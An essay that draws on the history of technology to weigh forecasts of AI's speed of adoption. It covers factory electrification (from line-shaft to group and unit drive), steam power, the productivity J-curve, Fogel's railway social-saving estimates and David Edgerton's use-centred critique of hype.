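# The history of technology as evidence about the future of AI

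## What historians of technology are asked to judge about AI

Historians of technology study how people have made, used and abandoned tools, machines and techniques. Economists, journalists and professional forecasters now draw on their research when they argue about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will change ordinary work, whether the present excitement will last, and whether progress can speed up sharply without warning. The histories of the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer are among the few pieces of hard evidence on these questions.

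Predictions of how soon AI will transform society range from a few years to decades. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a Californian research group called the AI Futures Project, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) become better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and an arms race between the United States and China follows, as Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) recounted. The same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan told the online magazine Persuasion that he expects the transformation to take decades rather than months. That December, the IMF's magazine (2025) similarly argued that AI may rival steam,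 electricity and computing, but that its full economic impact will take time if earlier cases are a guide.

People who can all inspect the same AI systems still reach very different conclusions about them. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this disagreement is mostly about history and only partly about machines. They divide the disputants into "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what span of time a technological prediction should cover, and what path technologies follow in the long run. Historians have a great deal of material on the last two questions. Fisher and Severini accept that other questions, such as whether present methods will run short of computing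 power, are technical. Their account explains why so many people with no training in history keep making historical arguments.

### Invention, innovation, diffusion

Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "arrived" loosely when they talk about a technology. Historians and economists distinguish three stages. Invention is the creation of a new technique, such as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Innovation is turning a technique into a usable product, as OpenAI did when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Diffusion is the product's spread among users, for instance from the first accountancy firm that relies on a chatbot for its daily work to the last.

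Economists call the most important technologies general-purpose technologies. People use them across most of the economy, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Electricity, for example, lit houses, drove factory machines and made the domestic refrigerator practical.

In the study of forecasting, an outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, leaving aside the details of the present one. For example, a couple who want to know when their new kitchen will be ready could ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took and ignore the builder's schedule. The set of past cases used, here the neighbours' kitchens, is called the reference class. The choice of class matters, because the couple might get a different date if they counted only kitchens fitted by their own builder. The choice is much harder for AI because there is no agreement on which past cases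 are similar to it.

Distinguishing invention from diffusion narrows the disagreement between the two camps a little. *AI 2027* is largely a forecast about invention, while Narayanan's forecast of decades is mainly about diffusion. A system could outperform most office workers in 2027 and still not reach most offices until 2050. The forecasts still conflict, because fast invention might itself shorten diffusion and because some consequences need hardly any diffusion. An arms race, for example, requires only that a few governments and companies have the systems.

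### Who speaks for history

Several groups bring the past to bear on AI, and their methods have little in common.

Historians of technology work mostly from documents about particular cases, and they ask who chose a technique, who paid for it and who bore the harm. Few of them forecast. In a typical use of the field, an essay for the American Historical Association (2026), Douglas Sackman, a historian at the University of Puget Sound, compared the rush to put AI into teaching with the decision in the 1920s to put lead into petrol. Lead and ethanol could both cure engine knock, but nobody could patent ethanol. Sackman concludes that teachers should be cautious with AI. His case bears on AI's risks but not on its speed. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a special issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*, is even less concerned with prediction. The contributors trace AI to techniques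 of management and control that go back to the 1500s, rather than to the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where the usual story starts, and they ask whose power those techniques have served.

Economic historians, and economists who read them, measure things such as output per worker, investment, and the share of firms that own a machine. EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy questions, takes this approach when it compares the AI boom with earlier surges of investment in new technology to examine in what sense it might be a bubble. The same training can also lead economists to be alarmed. In July 2026, nearly two hundred people, including prominent economists and AI experts, signed an open letter called *We Must Act Now*. *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution* (Wright, 2026) reports that they present that revolution as a warning.

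Historians of computing know the most about AI's past, including its earlier periods of promise and disappointment. They have had to work against a literature written largely by AI researchers about themselves, as Colin Garvey complains in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*.

Finally, forecasters borrow from all of these and add extrapolation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of their methods, describes an early example, the "hardware parity" argument of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the estimated computing capacity of the human brain. Extrapolation is older than computers, and one of the first to practice it was the historian Henry Adams. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1904 Adams used the rate at which coal output doubled to derive a "Law of Acceleration" for technology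 in general. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. His mistake doesn't prove that later extrapolations will fail, but it shows that historical data can support forecasts of fast progress as easily as slow progress.

### Three claims and a challenge

Out of this mixed literature come three claims that matter for AI.

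Historians of technology are asked to judge the claim that technologies spread slowly. On this view, decades pass between an invention and its full effect on the economy because users must rebuild workplaces, learn skills and change rules before they benefit from the new technique. Measurements of past diffusion and early figures on AI can support or weaken this claim.

Investors and the press often expect too much of a new technology too soon, and disappointment follows. Widder and Hicks's *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* applies this pattern to chatbots and image generators. The pattern is weaker evidence about the far future than it seems, because a technology can disappoint its first investors and still transform the economy later, as the railways did.

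Inventions that look sudden usually follow a long run of smaller steps, and measured performance seldom leaps far above its earlier trend. Steady progress can still be fast, though people often take this pattern as a reason to expect slow change. A quantity that doubles every few months stays on its trend and still transforms whatever depends on it. Fisher and Severini present Kurzweil as a gradualist of this sort. In his account, each technology levels off in an S-curve, a steeper one takes over, and the successive curves add up to smooth exponential growth.

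The same challenge applies to all three: AI may speed up both its own improvement and its own spread. Electric motors could not design better motors or retrain factory workers. AI systems already write software, and a capable enough one might do much of the research needed to build its successor (recursive self-improvement) and much of the tedious work of fitting itself into a firm. That would remove some of the causes of slow diffusion. Past trends would also be a poor baseline for what counts as a jump, because they reflect the speed of human researchers. The pattern of hype could break too, if results caught up with promises before investors lost patience.

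Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, set out a version of the idea in a 1993 paper for NASA. According to Fisher and Severini, he named three forces: steadily accelerating technology, an eventual "intelligence explosion", and people's desire to get there before their competitors. Vinge thought the outcome inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful and made it conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible at all.

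Historians of technology are asked to judge how much weight to give the claim that AI is new. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, admits that it is odd to look to the past for guidance on a radical invention, since by definition nobody has seen it before. He does so anyway because many radical technologies were introduced in the last two centuries, each unprecedented in its day. The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks this is dangerous. He argues that people facing uncertainty reach for a familiar episode and come away with a story that ends reassuringly, so they underestimate how new their situation is.

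Both have a point, but neither settles the matter in general. Every technology is new in some respect, so what matters is whether the new feature affects the cause of the old pattern. If factories were slow to electrify because managers had to redesign buildings, then AI's ability to write code changes little for a firm held back by its building, though it may change a lot for a firm short of programmers. Counting slow past cases cannot distinguish these situations, so each of the three claims needs evidence of a causal mechanism as well as a measurement.

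### The historians who were not in the room

In June 2024 Colleen Dunlavy, a historian of business and technology, told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that historians of technology were "largely absent" from debates over what generative AI (systems that produce text or images) will do to the historian's profession. Her talk, Dunlavy (2024), *A View from the Periphery, Thoughts on AI, and a Glance Backward*, is often relevant to AI forecasting, but this remark was only about those debates.

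Her evidence is a few counts of how many historians were included. The *American Historical Review* ran a forum on AI and the practice of history in September 2023, and one of its seven contributors was a historian. The same historian was the only one among the four speakers on a panel that Britain's Royal Historical Society planned for July 2024. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, only a few of the many affiliates were historians. This sample is small and comes largely from the web, and it cannot show that historians of technology had nothing to say about AI and the economy. It does show that organisers in historians' own institutions planned discussions of a new technology and left out the people who study new technologies.

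Dunlavy offers two explanations for the absence of historians of technology, both as questions. It might be an accident of networks, in which enterprising people formed circles and found funding, and historians of technology happened not to be among them. Or it might reflect the state of the field. She does not choose between them, though parts of her own career point toward the second. A history department hired her, and nothing there kept her in the history of technology, so her research moved from railways to corporations. In the 1990s she had also lost patience with the school that then dominated the field, the "social construction of technology". It explains the form a technology takes by the social groups that contend over it, and given her background in political science, its idea of power seemed too thin to her.

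Dunlavy's remedy draws on an older project. In 1902 Andrew Carnegie endowed a research institution that soon began a vast economic history of the United States, covering technology, labour, finance and law together. The project had 204 scholars at work by 1908 and a yearly budget that Dunlavy converts, as a share of national output, to about $31 million today. After the Second World War the subject split into specialisms, including the history of technology, that no longer shared a common story. Dunlavy presents the old breadth as a model for a revival and does not say that its loss caused the present silence. The loss may still help explain it, because no single specialism covers the question of how AI will change a whole economy.

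Historians have since said somewhat more about AI. At the Society for the History of Technology's October 2025 meeting, Esselborn, Götter and colleagues (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Teaching History of Technology*) organised a roundtable on AI in teaching the subject with Matthew Jones of Princeton, the only historian Dunlavy had found both in the journal's forum and on the Royal Historical Society's panel. The American Historical Association has invited essays, until the end of December 2026, that place AI within the histories of labour, empire and industry. Its editors say that supposedly "unprecedented" phenomena very often have precedents. When Ceruzzi (2026, *Call for papers, American Historical Association*) forwarded the invitation to a mailing list of historians of computing, the replies were pleased but somewhat wry. James Cortada, a member of the association since 1969, noted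 that its journal had never reviewed any of his dozen or so books on technology and computing. These efforts concern teaching and historical context, and hardly any address how fast AI will spread.

That question has therefore been taken up mostly by outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, Krugman is an economist, and Azeem Azhar and John Burn-Murdoch, whom Krugman names among those relying heavily on the example of electrification, are commentators. The main exception is the historian David Edgerton, who gave sceptical evidence on AI to a House of Lords committee in 2017 (Computer Weekly, *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee*, 2017). Coming from outside a discipline doesn't make an argument worse, but outsiders tend to know only a few cases well. On the computing historians' mailing list, Peter Meyer, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor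 Statistics, called economists' historical comparisons for AI "not bad" but sometimes "too compressed or shallow".

Electrification is the favourite case, and Krugman grants that it helped economists understand and predict the late payoff from computers. He thinks two other episodes should count equally. Productivity rose greatly after the Second World War without radical new technologies to drive it, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Electrification alone suggests that AI's benefits will come late and be large, but the computer boom gives forecasters reason to fear that they will come late and then stop.

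## Why electricity took decades to change factories

The electrification story that commentators now apply to AI comes mostly from two papers. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983), an energy analyst at Oak Ridge, used decades of engineering journals to trace how American manufacturers moved from steam engines to electric motors, telling the history largely through the engineers and salesmen who took part. The economic historian Paul David then used that history to explain why productivity was barely growing in his own day even though firms were buying computers in large numbers. David (1990) argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity would have puzzled an observer in 1900 in much the same way.

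Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5 percent of the machine-driving capacity in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not start growing rapidly until the 1920s, about forty years after factories first used electric motors. Engineers had understood most of the advantages of electric motors by about 1900, so lack of knowledge explains little of the delay.

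### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical American factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned every machine in the building. It drove iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter countershafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft regardless of the order the work required. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working. Estimates of the power lost in turning them ranged from a third to three-quarters of what the engine supplied.

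Factory owners first used the electric motor as a substitute for the steam engine. They kept the shafts and belts but turned them with a large motor, an arrangement that Devine calls electric line shaft drive. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The electricity came from a dam upriver. Some plants never moved beyond electric line shaft drive, and one shoe factory in Maine used it until 1962.

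During the 1890s other manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 departments. With this "group drive" a department could stop when it had no work, or run overtime without turning shafts across the whole plant. Managers could also bring related operations together in specialised shops. Retellings tend to omit this step. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, uses "group drive" to mean a single large motor that replaces the steam engine. Devine's distinction between the two matters because group drive was a real improvement, which gave owners a good reason to go no further. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer could not say whether group drive or a separate motor for each machine was better without knowing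 a plant's operating conditions.

The next step was "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and no shafts were needed. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and for light from lamps and skylights. Machines kept a steady speed because there were no belts to slip. Roofs and walls no longer had to carry heavy shafting, which made cheap single-storey buildings practical. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its floor.

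Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University, who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that driving machines with electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had helped to found a company that made electric motors, and people who speak at engineering meetings tend to be those whose projects went well, so his figure is a better guide to the results of a good conversion than to those of an average one.

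### What the statistics record

Devine set the growth of electric power beside productivity indexes that the economist John Kendrick had compiled, in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of machine-driving capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
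| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity's share of power capacity in American factories rose from almost nothing in 1899 to half in 1919. Output per hour rose by only 28 percent over those twenty years, then by 72 percent over the next ten. American manufacturers made 64 percent more goods in 1929 than in 1919, with about 5 percent fewer hours of work and 8 percent more capital.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) tracks total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of industry, so a common cause is more likely than a run of unrelated inventions.

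The usual conclusion is that unit drive, and the new layouts it allowed, produced the surge. The evidence for this is good but less direct than most retellings suggest. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used shafts, groups or single motors. Devine dates the spread of unit drive to the years after the First World War from debates in technical journals, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. Capacity figures are also an imperfect measure of the work motors did. A motor that serves one machine must meet that machine's peak demand, while a motor that serves a group can meet the average, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines. Electric motors therefore probably did less of the work in 1929 than their 78 percent share of capacity suggests.

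David also compared industries and found that productivity growth sped up more in those that had installed more motor capacity. He estimated that this accounted for about half of the acceleration of the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to his paper. David and Wright attributed part of the rest to changes in the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, just as the new plants made reliable staff more important.

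For a long time researchers had only such industry-wide totals. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, assembled records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Average wages rose, but skilled workers gained more than others and labour's share of income fell. These records support the link between electricity and productivity more strongly than any national total, though they cover only one state and are less informative about how much of the gain came from layout.

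### Why it made sense to wait

Fuel savings gave factory owners in 1900 little reason to switch quickly to electricity. Devine puts fuel at between half a percent and 3 percent of the cost of making a product, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, so it cut total costs by less than 1 percent. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, likewise finds that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established. The large savings came from changes in the flow of work, and owners mostly discovered them after buying the motors. An engineer at Crocker's company admitted that his firm had sold many systems by promising coal savings, and that customers then found other savings nobody had promised.

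Even an owner who foresaw all this might have kept his belts. Suppose a bolt costs 10 cents in wages and materials in a belt-driven plant and 8 cents in a new electric one, and the building and equipment for either plant add 3 cents a bolt. A newcomer has to build a plant, so he compares 13 cents with 11 and chooses electric. An established owner has already spent his 3 cents and can't get them back, so he compares 10 cents with 11 and keeps his old plant. He is right to do so until his building wears out or the gap in wages and materials exceeds 3 cents. The newest designs therefore appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery, where firms were building anyway.

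Other obstacles lay outside the owner's control. Makers of machine tools still designed them for belts in 1901, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for individual motors. A factory laid out around the flow of work also needed architects and engineers who knew how to design one. They learned by building such factories, and few owners were ordering them, so they learned slowly. According to Buteau's summary of David, the construction trade also consisted of many small firms, which slowed learning further.

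Factories also lacked cheap power. In 1909 they generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, and many small firms could not afford a generator. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Larger steam turbines and long-distance transmission had made central stations cheaper to run, but utilities needed many customers to use their capacity. Some recruited manufacturers. In 1905, for example, Detroit Edison offered to lend them motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge. Local regulation also played a part. David and Wright note that utility charges fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, once the companies had largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could raise capital for regional networks. Among the factories Damron studied, those near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, which fits the view that a lack of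 cheap power slowed adoption.

These are all complementary investments, meaning the buildings, tools, skills and networks that a technology needs before it pays off. They explain the delay better than conservatism does, and they explain why it varied between countries. Britain began its national grid late, building most of it between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British engineers could copy a system that Americans had spent decades working out. However, total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War but far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that schooling was one reason. American employers could hire many high-school graduates, who adapted easily to changing routines, while British apprenticeship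 was declining and nothing adequate had replaced it.

### Steam engines and cotton mills

Steam power was also slow to raise measured productivity. In his 2004 article *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to British growth, using the accounting methods that economists apply to computers. He found that steam added little before 1830 and that its effect peaked about a century after James Watt's engine of the 1760s.

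Steam's delayed payoff only partly resembles electricity's. Crafts ties it to high-pressure engines, which became widespread after 1850. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, so the engines themselves still had to improve. Devine observes that American manufacturers who moved from water to steam changed the design of their factories far less than manufacturers did with electric motors. A long delay can therefore occur because a technology isn't good enough yet or because its users aren't ready for it, and the date of the payoff alone isn't enough to determine which.

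The history of cotton spinning comes closer to isolating the effect of reorganisation. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, by Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer, compares French factories around 1800 with those around 1840. Mechanised spinning had forced mill owners to bring workers and machines together under one roof, which few of them knew how to do. Paper makers and ironmasters also adopted new techniques but already worked in large plants. The early cotton mills varied widely in productivity, and much of the industry's later productivity growth came from the closure of the worst ones. In paper and iron, the gains were spread more evenly. The paper attributes this difference to spinners learning by trial and error how to run a factory, with those who guessed badly going out of business. This adds a second reason for the delay, besides the sunk cost of old plant,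 because even a new mill could be badly organised.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work takes time and money, and national statistics miss most of this investment. Statisticians record an investment when a firm buys a machine, but when its staff spend a year working out how to use it, they mostly record wages with no matching output. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2021 article by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, models the effect on measured productivity. Measured productivity is too low while firms are making the hidden investment. Later it grows too fast, because the redesign increases sales but statisticians don't count it as an input. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

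Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make 10 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work while the other ninety make 900 units a year. Statisticians divide 900 by 100 employees and report that productivity fell 10 percent. But if the redesign is valued at what it cost, 100 units a year, the firm produced as much as before. In the third year, all 100 employees return to production and make 1,200 units, which the statistics record as a 20 percent rise in productivity from the level before the redesign. But the firm is now also using a redesign worth 200 units. If wear and a normal return on it come to 50 units a year, the firm's inputs are worth 1,050 units, and its productivity has risen by about 14 percent.

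| | Units sold | Output per employee in the statistics | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| During the redesign | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| Afterwards | 1,200 | 12 | 11.4 |

For computers, the three economists found that counting hidden investment connected with hardware and software put American total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure by the end of 2017. They estimated that investment partly from stock-market values, which assumes that investors were pricing real know-how rather than just being optimistic. Anyone disappointed by a technology's results can also claim that its gains are hidden, so the argument can be tested only with a separate measure of the investment.

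Electrification only partly fits the J-curve. Slow growth followed by fast growth is well established for this period, but the initial dip is doubtful. *Technological Innovations* (1997), a theoretical paper on slumps and booms, attributes to David the view that the dynamo initially caused a slump in output. Devine's table, which gives figures at ten-year intervals, shows no such slump: manufacturing output rose by 58 percent from 1899 to 1909 and by 41 percent in the next decade. Output per hour also kept rising, though more slowly. Output per unit of capital did fall until 1919, and David explains part of this by owners adding motors while keeping their old shafts and engines. But that ratio had already dropped by 30 percent between 1879 and 1899, when factories had hardly any motors.

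### Did computers repeat the pattern?

David's comparison could be tested, because the computer's economic effects were still emerging. He compared the microprocessor of about 1970 to the first central power stations of 1881, which made 1990 the equivalent of 1900. Only about a tenth of the world's businesses then used computers. The Independent reported calculations by the economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh that computers had added just 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 1973 to 1990, and 0.16 points from 1990 to 1996. On David's view, these small gains were no reason for despair.

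American productivity growth then picked up in the second half of the 1990s, which seemed to support him. But the economist Robert Gordon, in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), traced the acceleration to the factories that made computers and other durable goods, and to heavier spending on computers elsewhere. If he was right, firms outside those industries were buying more equipment without becoming much better at using it. When factories electrified, by contrast, productivity growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing at once. Gordon also thought the most valuable uses of computers had come first, so still cheaper machines would add less and less.

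Later events mostly supported him. The boom faded in the mid-2000s, and productivity growth in the United States was weak in the 2010s, which should have matched the 1920s on David's timeline. The comparison with electricity had been a good reason for patience in 1990, but it was a poor guide to how large the payoff would be or how long it would last. David and Wright had warned against using it that way, writing in 1999 that history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge must come or when.

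David also saw a reason why computers might take longer than dynamos to raise productivity. A steam-driven mill eventually wears out, and its owner then has to decide what to build in its place, but a firm can keep the same files, procedures and reporting lines indefinitely. Most offices that now buy AI tools are in that position, so physical wear won't force them to reorganize.

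## Old technologies that stay in use

The Maine shoe factory that ran its machines from overhead shafts until 1962 rarely appears in histories of electricity, because its owners did nothing new. The British historian David Edgerton thinks such users deserve much more attention. In *From innovation to use* (1999), he complained that most English-speaking historians of technology were studying innovation and mistaking it for technology. He also quotes the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who observed that historians focused on who did something first and paid almost no attention to how quickly others adopted it.

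Edgerton's alternative, developed in his 2006 book *The Shock of the Old*, is use-centred history, which studies the techniques people actually use, including old ones. The techniques that matter most in daily life are rarely the newest. *Technology and Its Discontents*, a strategy+business interview about the book, gives examples ranging from aspirin to the internal combustion engine. The date of an invention is also a poor guide to when it became important. Electric motors, for example, helped factories most about forty years after manufacturers first installed them. Wide use does not prove that a technology is important, because people might have managed almost as well with something else.

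Raven (2026), in *shock therapy for the hype hustle*, quotes approvingly from the preface Edgerton added to his book in 2019. Edgerton sees imitation as the typical activity of the modern age, with most change coming from people copying and adapting what others already have. Raven concedes a weakness that some of his colleagues see in the book, which is that Edgerton corrects other people's history without writing one to replace it.

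### Horses and bicycles

Edgerton's best-known example is the military use of horses. The British Army began the First World War with 25,000 horses and ended it with over half a million, plus 47,000 camels, according to The Independent's *The Shock of the Old, by David Edgerton*. The journalist Sam Leith writes that the German army used 1.8 million horses in that war and 2.7 million in the next. *A Horse Is a Horse, of Course* (Klinkenborg, 2018) explains that a more mechanised war needed more animals because armies had many more machines to pull, and much heavier ones. By December 1941, German tank armies in Russia were using horses again.

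These figures show how much armies used horses, not how good horses were. Germany relied on them largely because it was short of lorries and fuel. The British and American armies had plenty of both and used far fewer horses, mostly where lorries could not go. The historian of science Steven Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, mentions an American mountain division that took more than 10,000 horses and mules to Italy.

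Bicycles are a peacetime example. Around 2000, factories worldwide made roughly 100 million bicycles and about 40 million cars a year, although most people would call the twentieth century the age of the car. But a car usually carries people much farther in a year than a bicycle does, so comparing production numbers favours the bicycle. Much of the growth in bicycle production after 1970 came from China and other Asian countries, which histories of Western invention tend to leave out.

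### Comparing a technology with its best alternative

Counting users can mislead, so Edgerton also asks what people would have done without a technology. His example of a poor use of resources is the V-2, the German rocket that engineers later treated as the ancestor of space travel. Germany fired about 3,000, each carrying roughly a tonne of explosive, so the whole campaign delivered about as much explosive as one very heavy night raid by British bombers. American analysts estimated after the war that Germany could have built about 24,000 fighter aircraft with the effort it spent on V-weapons. The historian Michael Neufeld calculated that the rockets killed about 5,000 people, while some 10,000 prisoners died building them.

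The economic historian Robert Fogel had applied the same test to a much more successful technology in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians believed that the United States could not have grown rich without railways. Fogel asked what it would have cost to move the farm goods shipped by rail in 1890 by boat and wagon instead. He called the difference between that cost and the actual one the "social saving".

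Long-distance shipping from the Midwest to the East and South appeared cheaper by boat than by train because rates on canals and lakes were low. Fogel then added the costs that those rates left out.

| Long-distance farm freight, 1890 | Saving from railways ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Freight charges alone | −38 |
| Cargo lost or damaged on the water | 6 |
| Loading and unloading between boats and other transport | 16 |
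| Extra wagon journeys | 23 |
| Canal construction costs that tolls did not cover | 18 |
| Slow journeys and winter closures, which forced merchants to hold more stock | 48 |
| Total | 73 |

This total came to 0.6 percent of national product. Short journeys from farms to local markets mattered more, since many farmers lived near a railway and far from a river. Fogel assumed that land more than about 40 miles from navigable water would no longer have been farmed commercially, and he put the loss at $248 million, or 2.1 percent. The two figures add up to 2.7 percent, about eight months of growth for an economy growing 4 percent a year. If Americans had dug another 5,000 miles of canals and improved their roads, the combined loss would have fallen to 1.8 percent.

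Critics objected that Fogel had left out passengers and most other freight. Albert Fishlow, who counted more of the traffic, put the saving from railroads at about 4 percent of national product as early as 1859. Others doubted that canals could have carried so much extra traffic without raising their charges. Paul David made a deeper objection, that Fogel had changed only the cost of transport and kept the rest of the economy as it was. Cheap transport lets a factory sell over a wider area, and a factory that sells more can often produce more cheaply.

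Later economists tried to account for how the rest of the economy would have changed without railways. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) estimated from farmland values that losing the railways in 1890 would have cost 3.2 percent of national product a year, close to Fogel's figure. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg then studied manufacturing and concluded that the country's productivity would have been more than a quarter lower. They argue that many firms were producing too little, because another dollar spent on labour or materials would have yielded well over a dollar's worth of goods. In their account, railways led these firms to expand, and the country gained much more than it saved on freight. Their result depends heavily on the size of that gap between cost and value.

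The same technology can therefore appear to add either 2 percent or more than 25 percent. Fogel's method is most reliable for a technology that does an existing task more cheaply. It probably understates the effect of a technology that changes which tasks people do, as a chatbot might if it gave legal advice to people who would otherwise have had none.

### Maintenance and borrowed hype

The American historians Lee Vinsel and Andrew Russell applied Edgerton's argument to the present. In their 2016 essay *Hail the Maintainers* and their 2020 book *The Innovation Delusion*, they argued that the people who keep things working, such as plumbers, nurses and system administrators, matter more to most lives than inventors do. They think governments and firms underpay for this work because they are preoccupied with novelty. A city that wins a grant for a new road, for example, also takes on decades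 of repairs that the grant does not cover.

In a 2021 essay, Vinsel also coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. For example, an advertising firm that boasts of controlling what people buy is unlikely to object to a book that warns of the same power. He mainly criticized writing about social media, but he saw the same habit in warnings about AI. This is sound advice on sources, since critics should check independently whether a product works. But promoters and critics can also agree because they are both right. Testing is the way to find out whether AI systems can do a given job, and the motives of the people who say they can are weak evidence either way.

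### Edgerton on AI, in 2017 and since

On 19 December 2017 Edgerton gave evidence to the House of Lords AI Committee, which wanted to know whether the public was hearing accurate stories about AI. He traced the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", then popular at Davos, to the American sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes. In 1948 Barnes expected atomic energy and supersonic transport to bring about such a revolution. By the 1960s he had decided that the fourth had started in 1935 and a fifth was under way.

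Edgerton then read out a 1963 speech by Harold Wilson, the Labour leader, that could have been about AI. Wilson claimed that computers already had more memory and judgment than any human being, that white-collar work was changing faster than engineering because it was easier to program, and that machine tools could now reproduce themselves. Edgerton told the committee that, without evidence to the contrary, people should assume that most such talk is "just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago".

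Edgerton argued that societies invent far more techniques than they can use, so they have to reject most of them, and that the public has a duty to do so. He thought hype makes this harder and costs money. He said Britain had put far too much into atomic energy and supersonic flight, and would have been better off without Concorde and the advanced gas-cooled reactor. *Two British Errors*, a 1977 paper by the economist David Henderson, had reached much the same verdict. Concorde is hard to defend as a business, since only fourteen of the aircraft ever entered airline service. Edgerton also warned against telling children that AI would be the main influence on their job prospects. He said Brexit would probably matter more, and that "each individual new technique will have a small effect in relation to the total ...".

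The House of Lords AI Committee was not persuaded of the need for restraint. Its final report, *AI in the UK*, concluded that Britain was well placed to be among the world's leaders in AI.

Edgerton's economic remarks have held up fairly well. When Baroness Bakewell said that automatic cars would put all taxi and lorry drivers out of work, he replied, "If we have them". Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and most drivers still have their jobs. Britain's official forecasters have assumed since 2020 that Brexit will lower productivity by 4 percent in the long run, and nobody has yet shown that AI has had an effect of that size on the British economy. But Edgerton was comparing how Brexit and AI would affect children's prospects, and children who were at school in 2017 will be working into the 2060s.

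Edgerton's method was a poorer guide to what AI systems would be able to do. Less than five years after the hearing, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and such systems now write software and draft routine office documents. Wilson's claim that white-collar work is easier to automate than engineering was premature in 1963 but looks much less foolish today. A claim can be false for sixty years and then become true, so its age doesn't settle whether it is still false. Edgerton didn't forecast AI's abilities, and his rule allowed for contrary evidence, but it didn't specify what such evidence would look like.

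In a more recent interview with the podcast Generative Futures, Edgerton called comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb "desperately unoriginal", since people had already compared the Human Genome Project with the Manhattan Project. He also saw little use in the claim that AI will bring another Industrial Revolution. He thought the comparison with electricity "a bit richer", which seems to conflict with his statement that every technique has a small effect. David attributed about half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing productivity to electric motors, or roughly two percentage points a year. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the American economy, so the gain for the whole economy was perhaps half a point a year, or 5 percent over the decade.

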